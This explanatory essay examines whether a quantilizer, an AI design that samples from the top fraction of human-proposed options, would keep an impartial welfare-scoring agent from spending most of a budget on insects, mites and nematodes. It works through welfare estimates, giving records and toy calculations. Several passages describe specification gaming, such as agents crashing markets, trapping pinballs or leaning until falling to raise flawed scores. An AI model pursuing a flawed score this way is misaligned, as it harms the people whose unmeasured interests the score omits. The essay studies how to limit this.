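# Quantilizing over human choices about charity, policy and budgets: does it keep an impartial AI from spending mainly on insects?

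## Why an impartial welfare maximizer might spend everything on small animals, and what a quantilizer changes

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent. The agent ranks its options by some score, keeps the best-scoring fraction and picks one of those at random, with better odds for options people would propose more often. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the design in 2015 as an alternative to a maximizer, which always takes the option with the highest score. She was concerned with scores that omit something people care about.

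Suppose an agent must divide a given sum of money among causes such as malaria treatment, schools, better conditions for hens and the protection of wild insects. It scores each possible allocation by expected total welfare, giving equal weight to the welfare of every being that can feel. An impartial welfare maximizer always picks the allocation with the highest score. It might leave very little money for people, because the world holds an enormous number of insects, mites and worms, and if each has even a little welfare at stake, the total could be very large. A quantilizer that uses the same score but draws its options from records of what people have given, legislated and budgeted might behave quite differently. No published work appears to apply quantilization to this case, so the argument draws on separate literatures about soil animals, animal minds and AI design.

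### The multiplication

On this score, what a dollar achieves for a population of animals is the product of four numbers:

score per dollar = N × P × W × e

N is the number of animals in the population. P is the probability that they are sentient, meaning they can feel pleasure or pain. W is their welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst welfare an individual can have, on a scale where a human's range is 1. The last factor, e, is the fraction of its own range that the average animal in the population gains over a year from the dollar. For any wild population e is tiny, because one dollar affects almost none of the animals. The case for small animals is that N may be large enough to make the product larger than it is for other uses of the dollar.

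Biologists know N to within a modest factor, unlike the other three quantities. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) uses about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites to estimate that the world's soils hold roughly 10^19 arthropods, give or take a factor of two. Over 95% of these are mites and springtails, which are not insects. Soil ants, which are insects, number about 5 × 10^16. The sampling leans towards rich countries and seasons when the animals are plentiful, so the true error could be larger than stated. Nematodes, which are mostly microscopic roundworms, outnumber all of these. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther, in *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, put them at 4.4 × 10^20 in surface soils, a figure from their 2019 mapping study.

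In January 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, published a widely discussed set of estimates for P and W covering 11 farmed species. The researchers searched the literature for about a hundred traits that might go with richer or more intense feeling, built several models to turn the traits into welfare ranges, and then adjusted the results for the probability of sentience. The medians are 0.332 for chickens, 0.071 for bees, 0.013 for black soldier flies and 0.002 for silkworms. These figures already include P, so multiplying them by P again would count the doubt about sentience twice.

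The intervals around these estimates are very wide. For silkworms, the 5th percentile is zero and the 95th is 0.073. An expected-welfare score uses the mean rather than the median, and a long upper tail pulls the mean up. A 5% chance of 0.073 or more alone contributes at least 0.0036, nearly double the silkworm median. So even people who are unsure about insects end up giving them a fair amount of weight.

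Rethink Priorities also makes two philosophical assumptions, that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience and that equal amounts of it count equally in any species. It calls its numbers placeholders. *Weighing Animal Welfare*, the 2024 book that grew out of the project, addresses what its page describes as the lack of an accepted method for comparing welfare across species. Fischer, the project's leader, calls the estimates a starting point for research in *New Open Access Book*, but stands by the claim that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than human ones.

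Nobody in that project gave a figure for mites or springtails. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, an online post that extends the same multiplication to nematodes and microbes, reports that Fischer does not think the method applies to silkworms or anything as simple or simpler. That leaves the most numerous animals without a usable welfare range. We can still calculate how small the range would have to be for their numbers to stop mattering. The division below, which does not come from any of the sources, uses the population counts above and assumes a human population of eight billion.

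| Population | Number | Animals per human | P × W at which the population's total range equals humanity's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil ants | 5 × 10^16 | 6 million | 1.6 × 10^-7 |
| Soil arthropods | 10^19 | 1.25 billion | 8 × 10^-10 |
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10^20 | 55 billion | 1.8 × 10^-11 |

If a soil mite had the silkworm's welfare range of 0.002, soil arthropods would together have 2.5 million times the welfare range of humanity. If 0.002 is ten thousand times too high for a mite, the ratio is still 250. Small animals also come out ahead by neuron count, a measure that gives them much less weight and that Rethink Priorities declines to use on its own. At about 300 neurons each, the world's soil nematodes have some 1.3 × 10^23 neurons. That is around 190 times as many as the roughly 7 × 10^20 in eight billion human brains, which have about 86 billion neurons each.

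All of this concerns how much welfare is at stake, but a budget buys changes in welfare. These depend on e, the factor people know least about. An example from Rethink Priorities shows how the conversion works. Its unit is the DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, which health economists use for one lost year of healthy human life. If a hen's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, and leaving a cage lifts her from halfway down the negative part of her range to a quarter of the way down, each hen gains 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 DALYs averted per year. With the silkworm's welfare range of 0.002, the gain is 0.0005, so giving 2,000 insects the same relative improvement for a year averts the equivalent of one DALY. If, purely for illustration, a good health charity averts a DALY for $100, an insect programme does more good per dollar when each dollar gives that improvement to more than 20 insects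 for a year. This does not sound hard on a farm that holds millions of insects, but nobody knows what the improvement would consist of for mites in a forest floor.

### Sebo's two conclusions

The philosopher Jeff Sebo gave this worry its best-known form in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023), where he asks what follows if insects have less welfare than humans on average but more in total. He works within classical utilitarianism, which he divides into three claims: only pleasure is good in itself and only pain bad, a world is better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains in total, and the right act is the one that produces the best world. His factual assumptions are modest: many animals might be sentient, bigger brains and longer lives tend to bring a greater capacity for welfare, and it matters whether people can help and what helping leads to later. He uses utilitarianism to keep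 the problem manageable, but thinks most people in most situations should follow a mixed theory that also respects rights.

Sebo's title plays on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". Parfit observed that if total welfare is what counts, then for any population of very happy people there is a better, much larger one in which each life is barely worth living. Sebo's "rebugnant conclusion" is that a totalist who really had to choose between a small population of humans and a huge population of ants must prefer the ants, all else equal, if the ants would have more pleasure in total.

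The companion problem concerns probability. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment "Pascal's mugging", a stranger promises ever larger rewards for a small payment. At some point the promised reward grows faster than the listener's doubt, so paying has the higher expected value. Sebo points out that microbes raise the same problem. They certainly exist in astronomical numbers, but it is uncertain whether any of them feels anything. If the probability that they do is above zero and the population is large enough, their expected welfare can outweigh everyone else's. Sebo calls this "Pascal's bugging" and suggests nematodes as a plausible real example.

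He thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory, because the alternatives (giving up hedonism, totalism, maximization or standard decision theory) seem worse to him. He expects two considerations to limit how far the conclusions apply in practice. The first is tractability. People can currently improve the lives of large animals far more effectively than those of insects, most of which belong to species that produce huge broods and lose nearly all of them young. The second is indirect effects, because what happens to humanity will probably determine how many sentient beings exist in the far future and how well they live. He finds both considerations plausible but not decisive, and he expects the first to weaken as knowledge improves. He thinks people should already give small animals much more priority than they do.

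Sebo's rebugnant conclusion, in its pure form, compares two populations that someone might bring into existence. An agent with a budget mostly changes the lives of animals that exist already or will exist anyway, so it matters a great deal whether their welfare is positive or negative. If the average mite's life is bad on balance, spending "for the benefit of small animals" could mean spending to have fewer of them. The multiplication shows that the stakes are large either way, but not whether the average life is good or bad.

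### The yayfly calculation

An agent that searches for the highest score could consider engineered animals as well as those that evolved. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, takes his example from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, in which a character breeds gnats that hatch in the open sea, feed on kelp as larvae, and spend their few adult hours in constant ecstasy. The adults cannot eat or dodge predators because their maker removed those functions to free up space in the brain for pleasure.

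Schwitzgebel then compares the cost of keeping one human alive with the cost of running a yayfly farm. He gives the flies a 0.1% chance of being sentient. If they are, an average fly gets one millionth of the pleasure of a whole human lifetime. The resources that sustain one human for a day produce a hundred million flies, which at a thousandth of a gram each weigh 100 kilograms, about as much as a heavy adult. A human lives for 100,000 days, a figure he rounds up for simplicity. With one human lifetime's pleasure as the unit, the farm yields

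0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000.

The post mistakenly prints "a thousand" here; the factors he states multiply to ten thousand. His rounding of the human lifespan also favors the flies. At a more realistic 80 years, or about 29,000 days, the farm produces for fewer days per human life and the answer drops to roughly 2,900. The flies still outweigh the human at either figure. With the original factors, the chance of sentience would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in ten million for the two options to be equal.

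Schwitzgebel invites readers who find the result absurd to consider that classical utilitarianism, the theory that generates it, may be mistaken. The example is also useful for AI design. No charity runs a yayfly farm and no government budgets for one. The option exists only because someone looked for the cheapest possible pleasure, and a maximizer likewise looks for the cheapest possible unit of whatever its score counts.

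### Why the whole budget goes

It would be natural to expect an impartial agent to split its money, with a good deal for small animals and something for everyone else. Whether it does so depends on how quickly returns fall. If each extra dollar for a cause achieves as much as the one before, the total score of an allocation is

U = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is the money that goes to cause i and sᵢ is the score per dollar there. With the sum of the xᵢ fixed, the highest U comes from putting everything into the cause with the largest sᵢ. The size of the lead makes no difference. If one cause scores 1.00 per dollar and another 1.01, the second takes the entire budget, although an even split would have given up only half a percent of the score. And the estimates behind these numbers are uncertain by factors of hundreds or more.

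Falling returns soften this, but not necessarily by much. When each cause gets harder to advance as it receives more money, the best allocation makes the last dollar spent on each cause do the same amount of good. If returns rise with the logarithm of spending, so that every doubling of a cause's money adds the same benefit, each cause gets a share of the budget in proportion to its coefficient. If small animals have a coefficient a thousand times that of human causes, human causes receive about a thousandth of the money, or a million dollars out of a billion. If returns rise with the square root of spending instead, the shares are proportional to the squares of the coefficients, and human causes get about a millionth. The budget would be balanced only if the returns from helping small animals collapsed well before the money ran out. That could happen, since the field is tiny and may have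 few projects ready to fund, but a small budget may never reach the point where returns start to fall.

Tractability is a stronger constraint. If nobody knows how to improve a springtail's life, then e is close to zero in expectation, and a large N makes little difference. But this constraint lasts only as long as the ignorance does. A maximizer with a long horizon could fund research to end it, and that research would itself be spending on small animals.

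The remaining way to avoid this conclusion is to adopt a different theory of value. Dropping the assumption that welfare is only pleasure and pain changes little. Rethink Priorities reckons that it might cut the animal estimates by about two thirds, but small animals lead by a factor of thousands. Counting human welfare for more than animal welfare would work only with a very large multiplier. Ignoring very small probabilities would exclude microbes, and perhaps nematodes, but not obviously insects. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a set of tables covering 18 species, gives mean probabilities of sentience of 0.47 for bees and 0.30 for ants, which are not very small. For the nematode *C. elegans* the mean is 0.068 and the median 0.004, so most of the expected weight of nematodes comes from the minority of the estimate's range in which the worm has a fair chance of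 being sentient. Each of these changes replaces the score with another one, and a maximizer will still go to whatever extreme rates highest on the new score.

AI researchers worried about this habit well before anyone applied it to insects. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Another agent, meant to reduce cancer rates, might do it by spreading another fatal disease that kills people first. In each case the score captures part of what the designers wanted, and the highest-scoring plan achieves that part at the expense of the rest. Estimation errors make matters worse. Among thousands of plans with uncertain scores, the top one often ranks first because someone overestimated it.

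People still disagree about whether spending the entire budget on mites would be a mistake of this sort or the right answer to a question humans have been getting wrong. A maximizer would spend the money the same way in either case.

### The quantilizer

Taylor's proposal keeps the score and changes the rule for choosing. It needs a base distribution, which assigns to every allocation the probability that a person, or people in general, would propose it before anyone ranked the proposals. Write γ(a) for the base probability of allocation a, U(a) for its score, and q for a fraction between 0 and 1. Line the allocations up from the highest score to the lowest and walk down the line, adding up their base probabilities, until the sum reaches q. Call the allocations passed on the way T. A q-quantilizer picks allocation a with probability

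Q(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in T, and 0 otherwise.

If the last allocation would push the sum above q, only enough of its probability is counted to bring the total to exactly q. One could approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by drawing 10,000 allocations from the base distribution, ranking them by score, and choosing one of the top 100 at random. The top 1% here means 1% of the base probability, not 1% of all conceivable allocations, most of which no human would ever suggest.

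A toy case with invented numbers shows what q does. Four allocations are on the table, each putting the whole sum into one cause.

| Allocation | Score | Chance at q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local arts | 1 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poverty at home | 3 | 35% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Health in poor countries | 40 | 20% | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| Welfare of hens | 90 | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
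| *Expected score* | | *14* | *26.5* | *65* | *90* |

At q = 1 the agent imitates people, proposing each allocation as often as they do. As q shrinks, the score affects the choice more. Once q is no larger than the base probability of the best allocation, the agent always picks that allocation, so it has become a maximizer, but only over allocations that have some base probability. MIRI describes the agent between these two extremes as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Taylor proved that the expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

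MIRI presents quantilization as a precise form of satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. A plain threshold would not help much with insects, because spending the whole budget on mites would meet any threshold that funding a hospital meets, and the threshold does not determine which of the passing options to take. An agent with a threshold might even meet it by handing the money to a maximizer. A quantilizer bases its probabilities on γ, so an allocation or a manoeuvre that people would find bizarre gets little probability even when its score is very high. The drawback is that the outcome depends heavily on γ.

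If we add a fifth allocation to the toy case that spends the whole sum on soil mites, with a score of one million and a base probability of zero, the maximizer chooses it. The quantilizer's entries in the table stay the same at every value of q, but only because the base probability is zero. If one person in ten thousand would propose the mites, a quantilizer with q = 0.0001 would also choose them every time.

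## How often sampling from the top quantile would pick a small-animal budget

In that toy case, whether the quantilizer chose the soil mites depended on two small numbers, the share of people who would propose the mites and the fraction q that the agent keeps. A larger example shows how the two combine.

Suppose a record holds 10,000 allocations that people have made, and the base distribution gives each the same probability. Ten are small-animal budgets, which put more than half their money toward helping insects, mites, nematodes and similar animals. Each of the ten gives these animals 80%, and the other 9,990 allocations give them nothing. These figures were chosen for easy arithmetic, and real records may hold far fewer such budgets. The base rate p, the probability that one draw from the record is a small-animal budget, is 10/10,000 = 0.001. The average allocation gives small animals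 0.001 × 80% = 0.08% of its money.

### Ten budgets in ten thousand

Suppose also that the score ranks all ten above everything else in the record. The population figures make this plausible for an impartial score, provided somebody knows how to help the animals. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring allocations. These include all ten small-animal budgets, so the chance of picking one is 1%. With q = 0.01 it picks from 100 allocations, and the chance is 10%. With q = 0.001 it picks from only the ten small-animal budgets, so it is certain to pick one.

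The same steps work for any record. The kept allocations have a total base probability of q. If q is larger than p, the small-animal budgets account for p of that total, and if q is equal to p or smaller, they account for all of it. So

chance of a small-animal budget = the smaller of 1 and p/q.

| q | Allocations kept | Chance of a small-animal budget | Average share of money to small animals | Chance if the agent takes the best of 1/q draws |
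|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10% | 8% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 100% | 80% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100% | 80% | over 99.9% |

At q = 0.01, small animals get 8% of the money on average, but this average comes from a 90% chance that they get nothing and a 10% chance that they get 80%.

The chance of picking one of the ten budgets doesn't depend on how far ahead they are. They could score twice as much as the best hospital budget or a trillion times as much, and the chance at q = 0.01 would still be 10%. This limits the problem that Sebo calls Pascal's bugging. A bigger population can move a budget up the ranking, but it can't make a budget already at the top more likely to be picked. This protection requires q to be much larger than p, and it disappears once q falls to p or below.

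*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it. A random pick is very likely to be fine, even though nobody has checked every apple, but someone who searches hard by a flawed standard may end up with the rotten one.

The figure p/q is also an upper limit, because it assumes that all the small-animal budgets rank at the top. Suppose that five of the ten pay to protect insects and five pay to reduce their numbers, and that the score counts the average insect life as good. The five that protect insects then rank at the top and the other five at the bottom. This halves the chance of picking a small-animal budget, to 0.5% at q = 0.1, 5% at q = 0.01 and 50% at q = 0.001, where five ordinary budgets fill the rest of the top ten.

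A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, worries that a clever system could produce thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous plan and crowd the top of the list with them. The reply is that the options come from a model of what trusted people would do, not from the system that ranks them. In the running example, splitting one small-animal budget into a thousand near-copies changes nothing if the copies share the original's base probability. But if each copy enters the record as a separate allocation with full weight, p rises about a hundredfold and the protection at q = 0.01 disappears.

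### Rank everything, or draw a few and keep the best

LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. One reason is that an agent in the open world can't score every action available to it. A computer can score every budget in a record of 10,000, but there is no complete list to rank if the base distribution is instead a model that generates new human-like budgets. Another commenter on the introductory post suggests a simpler substitute, drawing N options and taking the best.

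The agent picks a small-animal budget whenever its N draws include one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N (last column of the table). For 100 draws that is 9.5%, close to the quantilizer's 10%, and for 1,000 draws it is 63%. The stand-in never picks a small-animal budget more often than the quantilizer does, and its score is only slightly lower. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that the best of n draws beats a single fresh draw with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99% for n = 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 beats a fresh draw 99.5% of the time.

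### A maximizer confined to the same record

A maximizer limited to the same 10,000 allocations would choose one of the ten small-animal budgets every time. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) treats this maximizer as the limiting case of a quantilizer built on human demonstrations.

An unconfined maximizer could give small animals 100% of the money, or spend it on yayflies, whereas a confined one can't go beyond the most extreme budget in the record, which here gives small animals 80%. But that limit depends on the most extreme entry. If one person in the record had left an entire estate to a nematode sanctuary, and the score ranked that bequest first, the confined maximizer would copy it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would copy it one time in a hundred.

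### Choosing q

A higher q makes small-animal budgets less likely but also lets in mediocre allocations. At q = 0.5, the chance of a small-animal budget is only 0.2%, but the agent is choosing at random from the better half of everything people have funded, so it does little more good than they did. At q = 0.001, only the extreme budgets are left.

A good intermediate value of q exists only if the record has enough good ordinary budgets. If 490 of the 9,990 ordinary allocations are clearly better than the rest and rank just below the ten small-animal budgets, an agent with q = 0.05 keeps 500 allocations. It picks a small-animal budget 2% of the time and a good ordinary budget the other 98%. If there are only ten good ordinary budgets, no value of q works well. At q = 0.002 the agent picks a small-animal budget half the time, and at q = 0.01 it picks a small-animal budget 10% of the time,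 a good ordinary budget 10% of the time and a mediocre one the other 80%. Carey says more generally, in the forum post *When to use quantilization*, that quantilizing beats plain imitation only when there is a "sweet-spot" of fairly common actions that do substantially better than the average.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small language-model example that shows the same pattern. A model produces three possible outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores under a flawed reward are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare, worst output scores highest. The paper uses this example to show what hard optimization does. If we apply a quantilizer to the same numbers, average acceptability is 0.74 at q = 1, rises to 0.88 at q = 0.5, then falls to 0.80 at q = 0.1 and to 0.4 once q reaches 0.02,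 the base probability of the worst output.

How dangerous a low q is depends on how the score's errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that the effect of pushing the measure up depends critically on the tail of the gap between the measure and the true goal. If very large gaps are fairly common, pushing the measure up can make the true goal worse. Estimates of insect welfare seem to be such a case, because their intervals are very wide.

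The experimental evidence on q comes from simple simulated tasks. Carey compared quantilizers at q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 with agents that imitated human play and agents that optimized a flawed reward. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the reward measured how far it leaned, so the optimizer learned to lean until it fell over. In another, the optimizer trapped a pinball between two bumpers to run up points. The quantilizers did better than the optimizers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the pinball task and in the third task, driving a car out of a valley. Each result averages only five training runs. The records of human play were also small. The pinball task had 380 games, so a quantilizer at q = 0.01 learned from about four of them.

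### The cut-off measured in bits

We can also think of q as a limit on how much choosing the agent can do. Suppose an adviser knows the score of every allocation in a long list drawn at random from the base distribution, but can send only n bits to name one. The adviser can then pick the best of the first 2^n entries. About one in every 1/q entries is from the top fraction q, so the adviser needs about log₂(1/q) bits to name one. A quantilizer therefore does roughly as well as an optimizer with log₂(1/q) bits of choice, which is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1, 6.6 at q = 0.01 and 10 at q = 0.001. This match is accurate only to within a few bits, and each bit changes q by a factor of two.

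Finding one of the ten small-animal budgets takes log₂(1/p) bits, or about 10. An agent with 6.6 bits is about 3.3 bits short, and each missing bit halves its chance of success, so it succeeds with probability p/q, as before, or about one time in ten.

This equivalence also raises an objection. If a quantilizer is just an optimizer that has to send short messages, then ten bits are enough to name a terrible plan whenever one entry in a thousand is terrible. The objection is correct, but the risk depends heavily on the list. A list of human allocations leaves out plans that nobody would propose, so even a long message couldn't name one. If the list instead held all possible spending plans written as computer code, ten bits might be enough to pick out something very strange.

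In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen (2023) connects −log q to existing measures of an agent's intelligence, which are based on how small a fraction of random policies would do better. He suggests thinking of a 0.001-quantilizer over human actions as roughly as capable as a one-in-a-thousand person, but warns against trusting the comparison too far. The comparison is almost literally true in the running example, where an agent with q = 0.001 spends money like the one donor in a thousand who ranks highest by impartial welfare, and who gives mostly to small animals.

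### Deriving the cut-off from the score's errors

Gillen's main proposal is that designers should base q on how reliable the score is on ordinary options, instead of picking it by hand. The usual approach starts from a limit on acceptable harm, but he points out that nobody knows how much harm each option would do, or how much would be too much. Designers could instead test the score on examples held back while building it, and derive a ceiling on its average error for options of the same kind. The agent would then assume that the errors fall wherever they do the most damage within that ceiling, and choose the probabilities that give the highest guaranteed true value. A more reliable score would allow a smaller q.

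Taylor had already proved a version of this with a simpler kind of ceiling. If the score is off by at most k on average across the base distribution, the best guarantee comes from a quantilizer. The worst case is that all the error consists of overestimates of the options the agent chooses, and since a quantilizer multiplies the probability of any option by at most 1/q, it guarantees

expected score − k/q.

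Neither of them applied this to budgets, but we can apply it to the running example by assuming that each of the ten small-animal budgets scores 100, the 990 next-best allocations score 50 each, and the remaining 9,000 score 10 each. If k = 1, the guaranteed value is 13.05 at q = 1, 40.5 at q = 0.1, −45 at q = 0.01 and −900 at q = 0.001, so q = 0.1 is the best of these. Across all possible values of q, the agent does best to imitate the record (q = 1) when k is above 4.05, and to use q = 0.1 when k is between 0.05 and 4.05. When k falls below 0.05, the best q drops directly from 0.1 to 0.001, and the agent picks a small-animal budget every time.

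These scores are much closer together than an impartial count of welfare would make them. If we raise the small-animal score to a million and leave the rest alone, q = 0.1 is best only when k is between 999.95 and 1,003.95. Above that range the agent should imitate the record, and below it the agent should take one of the ten small-animal budgets. This is because it takes an average error of 1,000 to cast doubt on ten budgets that each score a million, and an error that large far exceeds the difference between a good hospital budget at 50 and a poor budget at 10. With scores like these, the method nearly always gives either plain imitation or the outcome the quantilizer was supposed to make unlikely. Designers could get a moderate q by compressing the scores first, but how much to compress them is a moral judgement about how much small animals count.

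Reliability is also hard to test. If designers hold back a tenth of the record, they should expect to find only one small-animal budget in it. They would also need to know the true value of each allocation they test, and no one can supply that for a choice between children and springtails. They could ask people to rate the allocations, but then the test would measure agreement with human opinion, and the dispute is about whether human opinion undervalues insects. The method better suits tasks like those Gillen has in mind, such as running an experiment or solving a mathematical problem, where people can judge the results. Even there, he concedes, a cap on optimization limits what the system can do, and users will be tempted to get around the cap.

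### Cutting off the very top

The agent could also exclude the top of the ranking, where the most extreme options are. It might sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles or, as a commenter on the introductory post suggests, between the 85th and 95th. Gillen's analysis gives this some support. With his more detailed ceiling on error, the best set of probabilities sometimes leaves out the top of the ranking because the estimates there are too noisy. Small-animal budgets are likely candidates for exclusion because their scores rest on guesses about what an insect can feel.

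In the running example, an agent that keeps the top 1% and then discards the top 0.1% throws out all ten small-animal budgets, so its chance of picking one falls from 10% to zero. If it discards only the top 0.05%, five of the ten remain among 95 allocations and the chance is 5.3%. The trim removes every small-animal budget only if it is at least as large as p. A designer who sets it at 0.1% because they know the record contains ten such budgets is in effect banning them, and the ban stops working if donors later add another ten.

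AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* says that trimming would probably help in practice, but that nobody can prove it without many extra assumptions. The example shows why. After the trim, the agent chooses among 90 ordinary budgets instead of 100 mixed ones, so the chance of picking each remaining budget rises from 1% to 1.11%. If the hidden harm is in those budgets, trimming makes things slightly worse. One reply to the commenter's suggestion was that the options just below the top probably include bad ones too. In a real record, budgets that give small animals 45% might well rank just below those that give 80%, and trimming would move the agent's choice to them. If the impartial score is right, trimming also discards the ten best budgets in the record.

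A more drastic version removes the randomness, so the agent always picks, say, the hundredth-best of the 10,000 allocations. In the running example, that is never a small-animal budget. But the agent would then be certain to choose an allocation that people choose one time in 10,000, and if that budget causes a harm that isn't counted in the score, the agent will cause it every time.

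## Which records of human allocation could serve, and what they give to small animals

The record with ten small-animal budgets in ten thousand was invented. Real records of how people divide money come from charity statistics, foundation databases, government accounts, city votes and psychology experiments. These rarely include p and usually give a mean share instead, which is the fraction of all the money that went to a cause.

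The mean share still gives an upper bound on p. Suppose small animals get 0.1% of all the money in a record. Donors who give them more than half of their budgets must then control less than 0.2% of the money, because otherwise their gifts alone would push the share above 0.1%. So if we draw allocations in proportion to their size, p is always less than twice the mean share. The mean share doesn't give a useful lower bound, because if every donor gave 0.1% of their money to small animals, the mean share would be 0.1% and p would be zero. Counting each donor once, whatever they gave, could raise or lower p, and that choice is part of turning a record into probabilities.

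### Money for insects and money spent on insects

In August 2025 the US Department of Agriculture announced a $750 million plant in Texas to breed New World screwworms, flies whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle and other mammals. The plant will sterilise the flies before release to shrink the wild population, since wild females that mate with them have no offspring. Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* counts $259.6 million a year of spending to help animals farmed or caught for food, across 211 organisations in 50 countries. The plant costs almost three times that amount.

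Most public spending related to insects seems to be of this kind. The World Bank approved $500 million in 2020 to fight desert locusts, and health agencies pay for bed nets and spraying against mosquitoes. A budget counts as a small-animal budget only if more than half the money goes to benefit small animals, so none of this spending qualifies.

Pollinator schemes are harder to classify. A government that pays farmers to sow flower strips helps wild bees, but usually because crops need pollinating. If a machine could pollinate them for less, much of the reason for the payment would disappear. The Xerces Society, an American conservation charity, protects invertebrates for their own sake, but it mainly protects species and habitats. A donor can care a great deal about the survival of a bumblebee species without having a view on whether the average bumblebee has a good life.

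The clearest cases are projects aimed at the welfare of individual animals, such as research into what farmed insects need or less painful slaughter for shrimp. Shrimp are a less certain fit because they are crustaceans, but Eevee (2024), in *How much funding do invertebrate welfare organizations get?*, puts them in the same cause area as insects, farmed or wild. They also fit the definition of small animals used for these budgets, since they are very numerous and people are unsure how much they can feel. Leaving them out would remove much of the known funding.

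Unless otherwise noted, the estimates below count spending on individual welfare, including that of shrimp. This is only a labelling choice, because the agent's score depends on what happens to the insects, not on the funders' motives. A pollinator scheme could therefore rank near the top even if its funders only wanted to increase apple yields.

### Household giving

Americans gave $617.20 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA's *U.S. charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Individuals gave $394.2 billion, bequests added $62.19 billion, and foundations and companies gave the rest. Environment and animals together received $24.57 billion, or 4.0%, the least of the nine types of recipient. This category includes both nature reserves and animal shelters, and Giving USA doesn't split it, so the share for animals is at most 4.0% and the share for insects is far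 lower.

We can estimate giving to farmed animals much more closely. WellBeing International (2026) puts the annual income of American farmed-animal groups at $120 million, up from about $8 million at the start of the century. That is 0.019% of American giving, which is probably a little high because a charity's income can include more than donations. Some 750 groups that protect horses raise $70–80 million, well over half as much as the groups for all farmed animals. Groups that specialise in laboratory animals spend around $10 million.

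Nobody appears to publish a total for spending on invertebrates, but the known sums are tiny. The Arthropoda Foundation granted about $160,000 in one recent year for seven studies of insect welfare, or about one dollar in every 3.9 million that Americans give. According to its launch appeal, *Help fund insect welfare science*, traditional science funders won't pay for such work. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money, have put their insect funding into advocacy instead. Spending on wild animal welfare is also small. Wild Animal Initiative, the best-known organisation in that field, spends a few million dollars a year on animals of all sizes.

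A deliberately generous guess is that Americans give $20 million a year for invertebrate welfare, half of it for wild invertebrates. Those amounts would be 0.0032% and 0.0016% of all giving. Doubling the 0.0032% puts p below 0.0065%, or about one in 15,000. Even if every such budget ranked at the top, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick one in less than 0.65% of draws. The invented record's p of 0.1% was at least fifteen times as high.

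Wider definitions change this a great deal. If conservation and pollinator projects count, the only firm ceiling on the mean share is the 4.0% that goes to the whole environment and animals category, so p could be as high as 8%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might then pick a small-animal budget every time. The real share must be far lower, because most of the money goes to dogs, cats, forests and rivers, but we can't tell from the published totals how much lower. If donations for mosquito nets also count, we have to add health and international affairs, which raises the ceiling on the share to 19%.

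Giving USA also lacks a list of donors to draw from. Its researchers estimate the totals mostly from tax data and economic models. To propose an allocation the way a household would, an agent needs to know how individual people divided their gifts.

The main British survey, commissioned by the Charities Aid Foundation (CAF), has that form. It asked 12,913 adults about their giving in 2025. Civil Society's *Charitable giving from Brits fell by 10% to £14bn last year* (2026) gives the resulting national total, £14 billion. According to Christian Today's *Britain’s culture of giving is becoming more 'fragile' as donations fall*, health charities received £2.08 billion, children's charities £1.49 billion and religious causes £1.29 billion, with animal welfare and overseas aid in the next two places. Animal welfare therefore got at most 9.2% of the total, and at least 5.2% if it came ahead of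 overseas aid, which received £727 million. The last exact figure, from UK Fundraising, was 9% in 2021.

So the British seem to give a larger share to animals than Americans do, even though the American category includes the environment. The British category covers both pets and wildlife, and there is no published figure for invertebrates within it. The survey also depends on people remembering their gifts, and it largely misses the very rich. Even within the sample, a few large donors raise the average. Lake (2026) reports in *Public donations dropped by nearly 10% between 2024 and 2025* that donors gave a mean of £65 a month but a median of only £26. The sample has 12,913 people, barely half of whom gave anything, so a kind of budget that one donor in 15,000 would choose will usually not appear in it.

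### Grants by large foundations

American foundations gave $117.15 billion in 2025. Their trustees and staff choose among applications and publish many of the grants in databases that list each recipient, date and amount. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is an obvious candidate because it funds both global health and animal welfare and has written at length about how it chooses.

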